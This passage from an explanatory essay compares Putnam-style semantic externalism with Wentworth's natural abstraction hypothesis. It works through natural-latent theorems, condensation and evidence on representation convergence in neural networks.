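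Putnam's definition contains a partial answer. The speaker says, or at least implies, "this *liquid* is water", which rules out the glass and the colour. But many kinds of liquid remain. The speaker also needs a prior concept of *liquid*, and its reference needs explaining too. Putnam says that "liquid" is a natural-kind term and does not try to analyse it.

Taking samples from many rivers helps, because it shows that "water" cannot mean the contents of one river. Speakers also refuse to call olive oil water, which rules out the wider kinds *liquid* and *hydrogen compounds*, since olive oil belongs to both. But no refusal can rule out the kind *watery stuff*, meaning anything clear and drinkable that fills lakes and falls as rain. On Earth, this kind covers practically the same samples as H₂O. The two differ only on planets like Twin Earth, which nobody had visited. The qua problem therefore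 threatens the second premise of Putnam's argument.

To choose H₂O, an externalist has to say that some kinds are better candidates than others. Putnam's *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) describes natural kinds as classes that people regard as important for explanation and whose usual features are held together or explained by a deeper mechanism. H₂O qualifies because its structure explains why water boils and freezes when it does. *Hydrogen compound* is too broad to explain this, and *watery stuff* only restates what needs explaining. David Lewis's proposal that reference favours more natural properties is a general version of the same reply.

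Putnam accepts that the reply works only if the samples share a suitable structure. If the liquids that people called "water" had shared only their surface features, those features would have determined what counted as water. Jade comes close to this, because the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that have the same texture but quite different chemistry. Putnam says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, XYZ would have been a kind of water. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turn out to have a single cause, while others are only clusters of symptoms. A word like "depression" could therefore refer to an underlying cause or to a cluster of symptoms, depending on what psychologists find.

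Putnam also accepts that people's interests help determine which properties are important. "Water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another, and people can even call XYZ "water" when they use it as water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this concession forces Putnam to replace the single relation of being the same substance with a series of relations that vary from theory to theory. Putnam seems untroubled by this variation in his later work. He says in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

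Teleosemantics has the same problem. Where H₂O and watery stuff always occurred together, a mechanism that led thirsty animals to one also led them to the other, so natural selection could not favour tracking one over the other. Demski's version has the advantage that a community of chemists who correct each other's use of "water" does distinguish the two. But they do so because they care about chemical structure, so their interests are again part of the explanation.

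### Doubts about reference

Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman, "We're all externalists now," but externalists disagree about what follows. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" is misleading, and Burge's work shows why. Oscar's thought is in his head, but his surroundings help determine which thought it is.

The linguist Noam Chomsky agrees that people use words to refer to things, but doubts that the words themselves have a relation of reference to the world that a scientific theory could describe. In *Language and Nature* (1995) he compares two cups. Someone fills the first from the tap and dips a tea bag into it, which makes it a cup of tea. The second is filled from a tap connected to a reservoir into which people have put tea as a purifier. The second cup contains water, even if a chemist could not tell its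 contents from those of the first.

The two cups hold the same stuff, so chemical composition alone cannot determine whether something is water in the everyday sense. Putnam could reply that he was describing only the predominant sense of the word, and that he had already allowed for impurities and for people's purposes. But the more such allowances he makes, the less the hidden structure determines what the word refers to. Chomsky's example still leaves much of externalism intact, since it does not show that XYZ is water or explain how Putnam can refer to elms.

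In *Concepts, Analysis, Generics and the Canberra Plan* (2012), the philosophers Mark Johnston and Sarah-Jane Leslie distinguish two things called "concepts". Psychologists use the term for the heuristics people use to sort things and guess their properties, such as the idea that birds are small, fly and sing. Something else determines the extension of "bird". Psychologists can therefore study what is in people's heads without a theory of reference, as an internalist would want, but their findings do not refute externalism.

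Putnam makes a similar point about stereotypes. English speakers have to know that tigers are supposed to have stripes, and someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not learned the word. But a tiger that lost its stripes would still be a tiger. The stereotype of gold includes its yellow colour, even though Putnam says chemically pure gold is nearly white.

This weakens the latent-variable account's support from psychology, because a variable can accurately describe how people recognise birds without settling which animals are birds. Wentworth could reply that flying and singing are only evidence about the variable's value. He would then have to say what in the world determines that value when the evidence is misleading, as it is for a penguin or a convincing fake diamond.

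## Why would convergence on the same abstractions make the two accounts agree?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests what could determine a latent variable's true value when the evidence is misleading. If the owner's concept *diamond* is a rough version of a summary that any accurate learner would find, that summary either applies to a stone or doesn't, whether or not the owner can tell. An externalist could accept the same answer if the summary also describes what miners and jewellers have been dealing with.

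### Three claims about abstraction

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can represent all the information relevant "far away" from it.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.
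- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.

One of his examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about how the balls started grows with each collision, until nothing is known about their exact positions and velocities. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box do not change, so only these quantities remain useful for predicting anything outside the box. They also underlie the ideal gas law, which lets physicists ignore individual molecules.

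Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Researchers could test both by simulating a realistic system in detail and checking whether a small summary captures the information that reaches distant parts of the system, and whether people recognise that summary as one of their own concepts. He considers convergence a more mathematical claim and hopes for theorems about which learners find which summaries.

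He has stated human-compatibility with varying confidence. In 2021 he wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. In a later interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he called this "an obvious next guess" and said it holds "for the most part". His evidence there is how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and everything else, so a baby who treated them all as equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a much shorter list of candidates. But evolution might have fitted that list to human needs, so other accurate learners could have a different one.

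### The argument

Wentworth does not connect these claims to semantic externalism, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It concerns a concept C, such as *diamond*, and a person's latent variable L for it.

1. Some part of the world has a low-dimensional summary S, which contains the information about it that is relevant far away (abstractability).
2. Any accurate world model contains approximately S (convergence).
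3. L is a version of S, with the same role in the person's model that S has in a more accurate one (human-compatibility).
4. So on the latent-variable account, C refers to whatever S summarises.
5. What S summarises also causes and regulates people's use of the word for C (regulation).
6. A concept refers to whatever causes and regulates the use of its word (a version of externalism).
7. So on the externalist account, C also refers to whatever S summarises.

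Convergence gives L a single true value, because people would get the same result whether they looked for L's counterpart in the model of an AI, an alien or a future physicist. But convergence alone does not make the two accounts agree. Suppose that every accurate learner finds the same million summaries and *diamond* is not among them. Abstractability and convergence would both be true, but nothing would follow about what *diamond* refers to. The agreement therefore depends mostly on human-compatibility, the only claim in the hypothesis that mentions human concepts.

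Regulation has to be a separate premise, since the first four steps do not cover how people came to use the word. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says Wentworth's project makes a similar assumption: it tries to learn human concepts from their causes, and assumes that the only important cause is the concept's referent. That assumption is more plausible for *tree* than for *justice*, because the human concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts, which owe a good deal to accidents of evolution.

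S must describe more than a cause of the word's use, since a cat on a dark night can cause someone to say "dog". The philosopher Richard Boyd gives a stricter condition in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. Dogs regulate the use of "dog" in this sense because people look again, correct one another and learn more about dogs.

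Convergence does not guarantee regulation. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes separately because both need to swim fast. Learners under similar pressures may likewise arrive at the same abstraction, but the cause may be a similarity between the learners rather than a feature of the world. For example, standard image classifiers mostly agree with people about which photographs show apples. Yet a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the photograph a toaster, so it had learned a somewhat different abstraction. If several classifiers shared this weakness, an externalist could infer little from their agreement about what "apple" refers to.

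One commenter on that essay replies that nearly all learners face the relevant pressures, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. Convergence under those pressures alone would be better evidence about the world, because a summary probably could not help such different learners predict unless it reflected a real pattern.

### An illustration: is the metal colder?

The word "hot" makes a useful illustration because one can check each premise against it. Suppose that an aluminium tray and a wooden board have been in a room at 20 °C all day, so both are at 20 °C. The tray feels much colder. Skin has a temperature of about 33 °C and loses heat to whichever object it touches, and aluminium draws that heat away much faster than wood does. When skin touches an object, the temperature where they meet is initially about

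T = (e₁ × 33 + e₂ × 20) / (e₁ + e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the effusivities of the skin and the object, which measure how readily each exchanges heat on contact. Rough values in the same units are 1,200 for skin, 24,000 for aluminium and 400 for wood. The formula gives about 21 °C for the tray and 30 °C for the board.

"Hot" and "cold" could be about temperature, or about felt heat, meaning how strongly an object warms or cools the skin. Abstractability holds for both, since temperature is a single number that summarizes the motions of a vast number of atoms, and felt heat depends on only a few numbers. Convergence is much more plausible for temperature, because any learner that predicts which way heat will flow needs temperature or something equivalent. Felt heat depends on having warm skin, so a learner without warm skin would have little use for the concept except to predict people.

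Human-compatibility depends on the person. Someone who sees that a thermometer gives the same reading for both objects might say, "Then the tray only feels colder." This suggests their variable was temperature all along and they were treating the feeling as evidence of it. Someone else might say that the tray is obviously colder and the thermometer must be measuring something different, in which case their variable is closer to felt heat.

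Felt heat regulates the word "hot" in a community that settles disputes about what is hot by touching things, while temperature regulates it in one that uses thermometers. This gives four combinations, with different answers to the question "Is the metal colder than the wood?"

| Person's variable | What regulates the word | Latent-variable account | Externalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Temperature | No | No |
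| Felt heat | Felt heat | Yes | Yes |
| Felt heat | Temperature | Yes | No |
| Temperature | Felt heat | No | Yes |

All four combinations are compatible with every accurate world model containing temperature, so we cannot infer from convergence on temperature which one we are in. For two bowls of the same soup, every row would give the same answers, because the bowl with the lower temperature also feels colder. The two accounts agree in ordinary cases like this because the rival candidates vary together.

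### Why some candidates are better than others

If someone had only used "hot" to compare bowls of soup, their use of the word would fit both temperature and felt heat. According to the philosopher David Lewis, a word that fits two properties refers to the more natural one, other things being equal. *Natural Properties* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "natural" here is the opposite of "arbitrary", not of "man-made", and that how natural a property is does not depend on what people think of it.

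*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) uses this idea to answer an argument of Putnam's. If the only constraint on what words refer to is that speakers' overall theory of the world should come out true, then almost any consistent theory will be true, provided the world contains enough things, because some way of matching words to things will always make it true. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams, 2005) discusses arguments of this type, which, if sound, would mean there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

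Lewis concludes that the world must make some referents more eligible than others. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them. He ranks the class of silver things above metal things, followed by green things and then "grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The correct interpretation of a language best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of its speakers' beliefs. Being a cat is much less natural than being a quark, but it fits what people say about cats far better than any property in fundamental physics.

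Lewis's proposal would help both accounts. A latent-variable theorist could use naturalness to choose between things that fill a variable's role equally well, and an externalist could use it to solve the qua problem. If naturalness led both to the same candidates, the accounts would agree more often. Lewis doesn't need convergence for this, because a class can be natural even if no mind ever discovers it.

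His measure of naturalness also differs from Wentworth's. The position of one molecule in a gas is close to fundamental physics, but collisions soon make it useless for predicting anything far away. The concept *tree* is far from fundamental physics but very useful for prediction. A learner that has to predict well with limited memory would store *tree* and ignore the molecule's position, so Wentworth's measure gives a better reason to expect learners to agree.

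Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters explains how a kind can be natural without a simple definition. Members of such a kind tend to share a cluster of properties, none of which is essential, and causal mechanisms keep the cluster together. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because they share ancestors, interbreed and develop in similar ways. Boyd's theory is closer to Wentworth's view of trees than Lewis's is, because observing some of the properties in a cluster helps a learner predict the rest.

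On Boyd's theory, the properties in a cluster can also maintain one another, as the symptoms of depression may. People who believed that a single hidden condition caused the symptoms would then be wrong, but their variable would still track something real. The boundaries of such a cluster may be unclear, since different mechanisms may support different ones. For example, biologists who group animals by ancestry do not always draw the same lines as those who group them by interbreeding.

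### When several abstractions fit

Even if all accurate minds share the same abstractions, a human concept may fit more than one of them. Lewis mentions the philosopher Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Newton's theory implies that an object's mass is the same for every observer and equals the object's momentum divided by its velocity. Physicists now know that no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, which increases with speed, equals momentum divided by velocity. For an object moving at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, which Newton had no way to notice.

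Both quantities are useful, and a physicist from another planet could presumably define both. Convergence could therefore be perfect and still not settle which one Newton's word referred to. Lewis accepts that in such cases the word refers equally to both, but he regards this moderate indeterminacy as harmless compared with the kind in Putnam's argument.

Wentworth partly answers worries about rival candidates. In a reply to comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he suggests that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none is arbitrarily close to another. A few examples are then enough for two people to understand what each other means by "snow", because even a rough indication distinguishes one abstraction from the rest. This rules out rivals that differ only slightly from S. It does not help with "mass", because rest mass and relativistic mass are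 clearly distinct concepts that gave almost the same results in every case Newton dealt with.

Another commenter separates the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that low-dimensional summaries are good for prediction, from the "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural theory of any given phenomenon. The commenter accepts only the first, because competing schools persist in science. Those schools may lack the evidence to settle their differences, so their persistence is weak evidence against uniqueness in the long run. But the argument also needs a form of uniqueness in the present, which is the extra premise that no other natural abstraction fits people's current use of the word about as well as S.

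If that premise fails, the two accounts can still agree. Perhaps neither Newton's beliefs nor the history of his word settled which of the same two quantities it referred to, in which case both accounts imply that its reference was indeterminate. The accounts disagree when a person's variable favours one candidate and the history of the word favours another, as in two of the four cases about the tray.

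### When no other mind shares the concept

The accounts can also agree without convergence. Suppose a person's variable for *water* already stands for whatever hidden cause explains the behaviour of these samples. The samples are then part of the variable's role, so what fills the role depends on what they are made of. Wentworth treats *tree* similarly when he observes that people who first saw cells in wood under a microscope did not conclude that they had been looking at "cell-trees" instead of trees. They had learned something about the kind their concept already referred to.

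Two-dimensional semantics, which the philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson helped to develop, makes this idea precise. It distinguishes what a word would refer to if a given world turned out to be the actual one from what the word refers to when people who live in the actual world talk about other possible worlds. For "water", the possibilities are:

| | Talking about a world with lakes of H₂O | Talking about a world with lakes of XYZ |
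|---|---|---|
| If the actual lakes contain H₂O | "Water" refers to H₂O | "Water" refers to H₂O |
| If the actual lakes contain XYZ | "Water" refers to XYZ | "Water" refers to XYZ |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives what Chalmers calls the word's primary intension, which assigns it a referent for each way the actual world might turn out. Each row gives a secondary intension, which assigns it a referent in each possible world, given which one is actual. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth share the primary intension, but different rows apply to them because different liquids surround them.

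A defender of the latent-variable account can say that a variable provides only the primary intension. The referent is the value of that intension at the actual world, which for Oscar is H₂O, as externalists maintain. This doesn't depend on other minds. The samples need a common hidden cause, so the world must have suitable structure, but Oscar could be the only creature that ever grouped them together. Convergence would still matter to the vault's owner in practice. *What Does the Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* proposes looking for natural abstractions in a predictor's model, which will not find *diamond* if the predictor has no such abstraction.

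The same approach can deal with elms and beeches. In what Lewis calls causal descriptivism, the description behind a word can mention the word itself and its causes. Someone's word "beech" may refer to beeches partly because they assume that beeches are the source, in some suitable way, of their uses of the word. The corresponding assumption about "elm" then picks out elms, even if the person believes nothing else that distinguishes the trees.

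Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, argues that naturalness usually affects reference as part of what speakers already take a word to mean. When people learn the facts about gold and fool's gold, they judge that "gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed class containing both. They expect less naturalness of some other words, such as "weight", which would presumably refer to mass if it had to refer to the most natural candidate quantity. If naturalness could overrule speakers' informed judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. *Reference Magnetism* similarly suggests that the conditions for being a tiger include belonging to an objectively natural class, so naturalness need not be an additional constraint.

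An externalist may suspect that this agreement is trivial, since any factor that externalists discover can become part of the description. According to Lewis, Kripke grudgingly admits that a description can match a causal theory's results, but doubts that anyone can state either kind of theory without circularity. Descriptions also cannot fix reference on their own, because Putnam's argument about true theories applies to a description of causes as much as to any other, as long as its own words could refer to anything. Lewis therefore holds that some constraint must actually govern reference, and that it is not enough for speakers to believe that one does. Chalmers agrees that something beyond speakers' theories must connect at least a few basic expressions to the world.

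It is also unclear how many human variables stand for a hidden cause. Few people could state such a description, but Chalmers looks at how speakers would judge a case if they knew the relevant facts, which doesn't require them to have a definition in mind. By that test, Keil's older children had a hidden-cause concept of raccoons, and someone who sees the thermometer and decides that the tray only feels colder has one of temperature. *Chair* does not pass the test, because learning that some chairs are plastic and others are wood does not lead anyone to conclude that one group was never really chairs.

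## What can be proved about when two world models share a concept?

The argument that the two accounts agree assumes convergence, which Wentworth has long hoped to support with theorems. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove one about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with completely different latent variables. The theorem gives the exact conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses.

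### Mediation and redundancy

Consider a box of gas that has settled to a single temperature. Let X₁ be the state of every molecule in one small region of the box, and X₂ the state of every molecule in another region some distance away. The temperature is a latent variable with two useful properties:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by examining the other, because collisions have scrambled everything else that connected them.
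- *Redundancy*: each region alone determines the temperature. A region contains so many molecules that their average energy gives the temperature almost exactly.

A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent, but many variables have only one. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two regions still share the rest of the information about the temperature. The temperature together with the speed of one molecule in the first region mediates, but it isn't redundant, because you can't learn that molecule's speed from the second region.

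The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but a short argument is enough when mediation and redundancy hold exactly. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

1. Fix a value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
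2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal.
3. Suppose each has probability p of taking some particular value. They both take it with probability p², because they are independent, and with probability p, because they are equal. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.
4. R therefore has only one possible value once M is fixed, which means that M determines R.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, and no mediator contains less information than it does. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

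### When can Alice count on a translation?

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows directly, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. The "only if" half holds because Bob may choose any mediator as his latent. He could use X₁ itself, since once he knows everything about the first region, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, so the first region alone determines it. Bob could also have used X₂, so the second region alone must determine Alice's latent too, which makes it redundant.

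If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he has no concept of temperature in any ordinary sense. He remembers every molecule in the first region and predicts the second from that. His latent contains the information in Alice's concept, but he has no variable that stands for temperature alone. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect most minds to have one. A natural latent is the least information that a mind must carry from one part of the world to predict another, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to store only that.

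### How much error does the theorem allow?

Few concepts satisfy the two conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It uses conditional entropy, H(R | M), which measures in bits how uncertain R remains, on average, to someone who knows M. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. With two parts, the bound is

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

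The term I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information the parts still share given M, so it measures how far M falls short of mediating between them. The other two terms measure how far each part falls short of determining R.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority result is approximately redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority. The two can differ when the coin is nearly fair, so seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. If Carol counts this error once for each batch, she gets an upper bound of about 0.12 bits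 on the uncertainty that remains about the first majority when the bias is known. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so she could count the error only once and lower the bound to 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give the bound in bits, and the following conversion into error rates is not theirs. If R is the answer to a yes/no question, someone who knows M can guess the likelier answer. If the less likely answer has probability p, the guess is wrong with probability p. The entropy of such a question is at least 2p bits, with equality only when p is 0 or ½. The average error rate is therefore at most half the average entropy, so a bound of 0.12 bits allows errors in at most 6% of cases.

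The error rate reaches 6% only if the uncertainty is as concentrated as possible, with the answer a toss-up in 12% of cases and certain in the rest. The same 0.12 bits spread evenly over all cases would give an error rate of about 1.6%. In Carol's example the uncertainty is concentrated. Someone who knew the bias would guess the majority wrong about 1.3% of the time, and nearly all of those mistakes would involve coins with a bias between 0.45 and 0.55.

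The same could happen with the diamond in the vault if one in a hundred of the situations the owner has in mind involves an excellent fake. Bob's latent could leave the owner's variable *diamond* completely undecided in all of those situations while adding only 0.01 bits to the average error. A small average error therefore guarantees little about rare cases, and this matters most when something is searching for them.

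### What does the theorem assume?

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the observables X₁ and X₂, to which they must assign exactly the same probabilities. The vault's owner uses the predictor because it forecasts better, so the two do not agree about everything the camera might show. They might still agree about how ordinary stones look and scratch while disagreeing about the effects of elaborate tampering, in which case the theorem could apply to the stones but not to the tampering.

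The two models must also divide the world into the same parts. A review of Wentworth's earlier mathematics gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side they are both on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

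Wentworth replies that physical causes act locally, which gives any learner a strong reason to divide the world into regions of space and time. How a learner describes the inside of each region then makes no difference. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists use the centre of mass all the time.

Each latent must also account for everything that connects the two parts. Depression may not meet this condition. If poor sleep directly causes low mood, the two symptoms remain correlated among people who are equally depressed, so a single variable for depression does not mediate between them.

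Finally, a natural latent must exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the parts are otherwise independent. Suppose two witnesses each answer "yes" half the time and agree nine times out of ten. No informative function of one witness's answer always equals a function of the other's, so the answers have no exact natural latent. Using the first witness's answer as an approximate latent leaves a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, almost half of the 1 bit of information in that answer.

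Everyday objects can also fail this condition. No single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so *dog* is not redundant over atoms. Larger parts reveal more, just as 500 rolls of a die reveal its bias far better than one roll. Wentworth suggests that a better condition might require most small random samples of the atoms to reveal the dog, but he found that the obvious way to make this precise does not work.

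Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of Alice's, which would determine hers exactly even though nobody could compute the translation in practice. The reviewers raised this problem about the earlier results, and Wentworth agreed and said it had become his main focus.

Some results in machine learning do limit the function. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) considers language models that learn to predict the next token, roughly the next word. It assumes that hidden concepts probabilistically generate both the text so far and the next token. If the data are varied enough, what the language model learns is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. A linear transformation uses only weighted sums, so it is far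 simpler than decryption. But this result depends on assumptions about how concepts produce text, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers any mediator Bob might use.

### Do Oscar and his counterpart share a concept?

The theorem applies to Twin Earth. Let X₁ and X₂ describe how two samples of the local liquid look, taste and behave. In 1750 Oscar and his counterpart expect the same things of their samples, so their models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. If each model has a natural latent for the liquid, the two latents determine each other. The theorem cannot distinguish H₂O from XYZ, because it depends only on these probabilities.

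Suppose that the observables X₁ and X₂ also include the result of a chemical test of each sample's composition. Before anyone runs the test, the two men may be equally unsure of the result while expecting every local sample to give the same one. Their models still agree, and the liquid's hidden composition is now a natural latent. Either sample's result would reveal it, and someone who already knew it would learn nothing more about one result from the other. Both men's models contain this variable, but its value is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. We would expect this from two-dimensional semantics, since the men share a primary intension and their surroundings determine the referent.

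Once chemists have run the assay, Oscar confidently predicts one result and his counterpart predicts the other. Their models no longer agree on the observables, so the theorem does not apply.

Jade is different because its composition is not redundant across pieces. One piece may be jadeite and the next nephrite, so an assay of the first does not show what the second is made of. This fits Putnam's view that a word refers to a hidden structure only if the samples share one.

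The theorem's result matches the externalist view of water only if the observables include the assay, which nobody could perform in 1750. If the assay is left out, the two men share a concept of watery stuff. An externalist could insist on including every test that anyone could ever perform, but the theorem doesn't justify this because it takes the observables as given. The qua problem therefore recurs as the question of which observables to include.

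### Does the theorem answer Wentworth's critics?

Most of the published criticism concerns Wentworth's earlier results. One of these, the telephone theorem, describes information passing along a chain of parts. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, the only information that survives consists of quantities that stay the same from one part to the next. The three reviewers objected that useful abstractions operate over finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy.

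Another alignment researcher, questioning Wentworth about his mathematics, found that a related theorem needed infinitely many variables. He asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the important one, and later said it was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely meets this objection, because it needs only two parts and quantifies the error.

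The same critic had a more basic objection to another of Wentworth's theorems, which assumes that a small summary of the observations captures everything relevant about the underlying variables. He thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, and he wanted to know why such summaries exist so often and how to find them. Wentworth conceded that the missing explanation was "a great big gap". The reviewers similarly pointed out that the telephone theorem sets no limit on the size of the surviving summary. Wentworth had cited it as evidence that such summaries are small, and he admitted that he had been too excited.

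In newer work, Wentworth and Lorell show what follows if a latent is redundant, but their theorem still does not imply that the world contains many redundant latents. Their result makes convergence more precise but leaves abstractability as an empirical claim. The theorem also applies to minds that have finished learning, so it does not show how much data or computation a mind would need to find a natural latent.

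The critic who asked about windows also expects that any definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include them will include a great many others. A mind's architecture, training and goals would then strongly affect which ones it uses. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees Alice a translation only if Bob has a latent that explains the same parts of the world. If Bob doesn't care how windows resemble one another, he may not have such a latent.

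### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but people have many concepts that overlap and build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems of latent variables. Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

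For example, suppose two stones come from the same packet, so they are either both diamond or both glass. Each stone is also either clear or tinted, independently of the other. If all possibilities are equally likely, it takes one bit to record the shared material and one more bit per stone to record whether it is clear or tinted. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

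| Notebooks | Describe stone 1 | Describe stone 2 | Describe both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the material, one for each tint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One complete notebook for each stone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Lowest possible* | *2* | *2* | *3* |

Only the first arrangement reaches the minimum in every column. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. The notebooks must also contain enough to answer the questions. *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives the example of a text about animals, where a notebook that records only the topic is not enough to tell whether a word was "cat" or "dog".

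Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. If we group one of Alice's notebooks with all of her notebooks that cover the same questions and others besides, Bob's notebooks with the same labels together contain exactly the same information. Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of condensation* (2026) that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. In that case, the natural latent goes in a notebook shared by every question, as the material does for the stones, and everything else goes in notebooks with one label each.

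Condensation has some of the same limits as natural latents. A perfect condensation exists only if every latent can be recovered from any one of the observables it affects, which is the same kind of redundancy that natural latents require. Demski notes that for some data even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed.

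In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat explores a weaker requirement, that any large enough share of the observables a latent affects should determine it. He imagines drawing biased dice from a bag and recording only sums of rolls from different dice. Many sums together can reveal a die's bias, though no single sum does. The weaker requirement suits *dog* better than full redundancy does, because a large enough collection of atoms can reveal a dog even though one atom cannot.

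Eisenstat also requires certain groups of latents to be nearly independent once the latents they have in common are known. He outlines a result that, under these conditions, two people's latents match one to one, provided that no two latents affect nearly the same observables. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that if the load on the clerk at the information desk is close to the minimum for every set of questions, both conditions hold approximately. The reverse is true only under a stronger version of the condition about recovering latents.

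Without the separation between latents, one-to-one matching can fail even when both people describe the same process well. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. Suppose Alice summarises a walk of 1,000 steps by the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Bob divides the walk at different points, including steps 480 and 520. None of his variables is the position at step 500, but the positions at steps 480 and 520 together usually give it to within a few steps. Similarly, a human concept could correspond to no single variable in an AI's model, even though a short calculation from several variables would approximately recover it.

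## Do separately trained AI systems arrive at the same abstractions?

The results on natural latents and condensation hold for models that meet certain conditions, and only experiments can show whether trained neural networks meet them. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by measuring how similarly networks trained by different teams represent the same inputs.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

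Each layer of a neural network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers call the network's representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs have vectors close together in each one. Comparing the vectors number by number makes no sense, because the networks may have different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently.

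In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on different data and with different objectives, and proposed that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to photographs and sentences.

For their main measure, Huh and colleagues took each test input, found the k inputs that each of two networks placed nearest to it, and computed the share of these neighbours that the networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though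 it had learned only from text.

The highest score in this second experiment was 0.16 out of 1. With k = 10, that means between one and two of ten neighbours were shared on average, while chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment plus noise.

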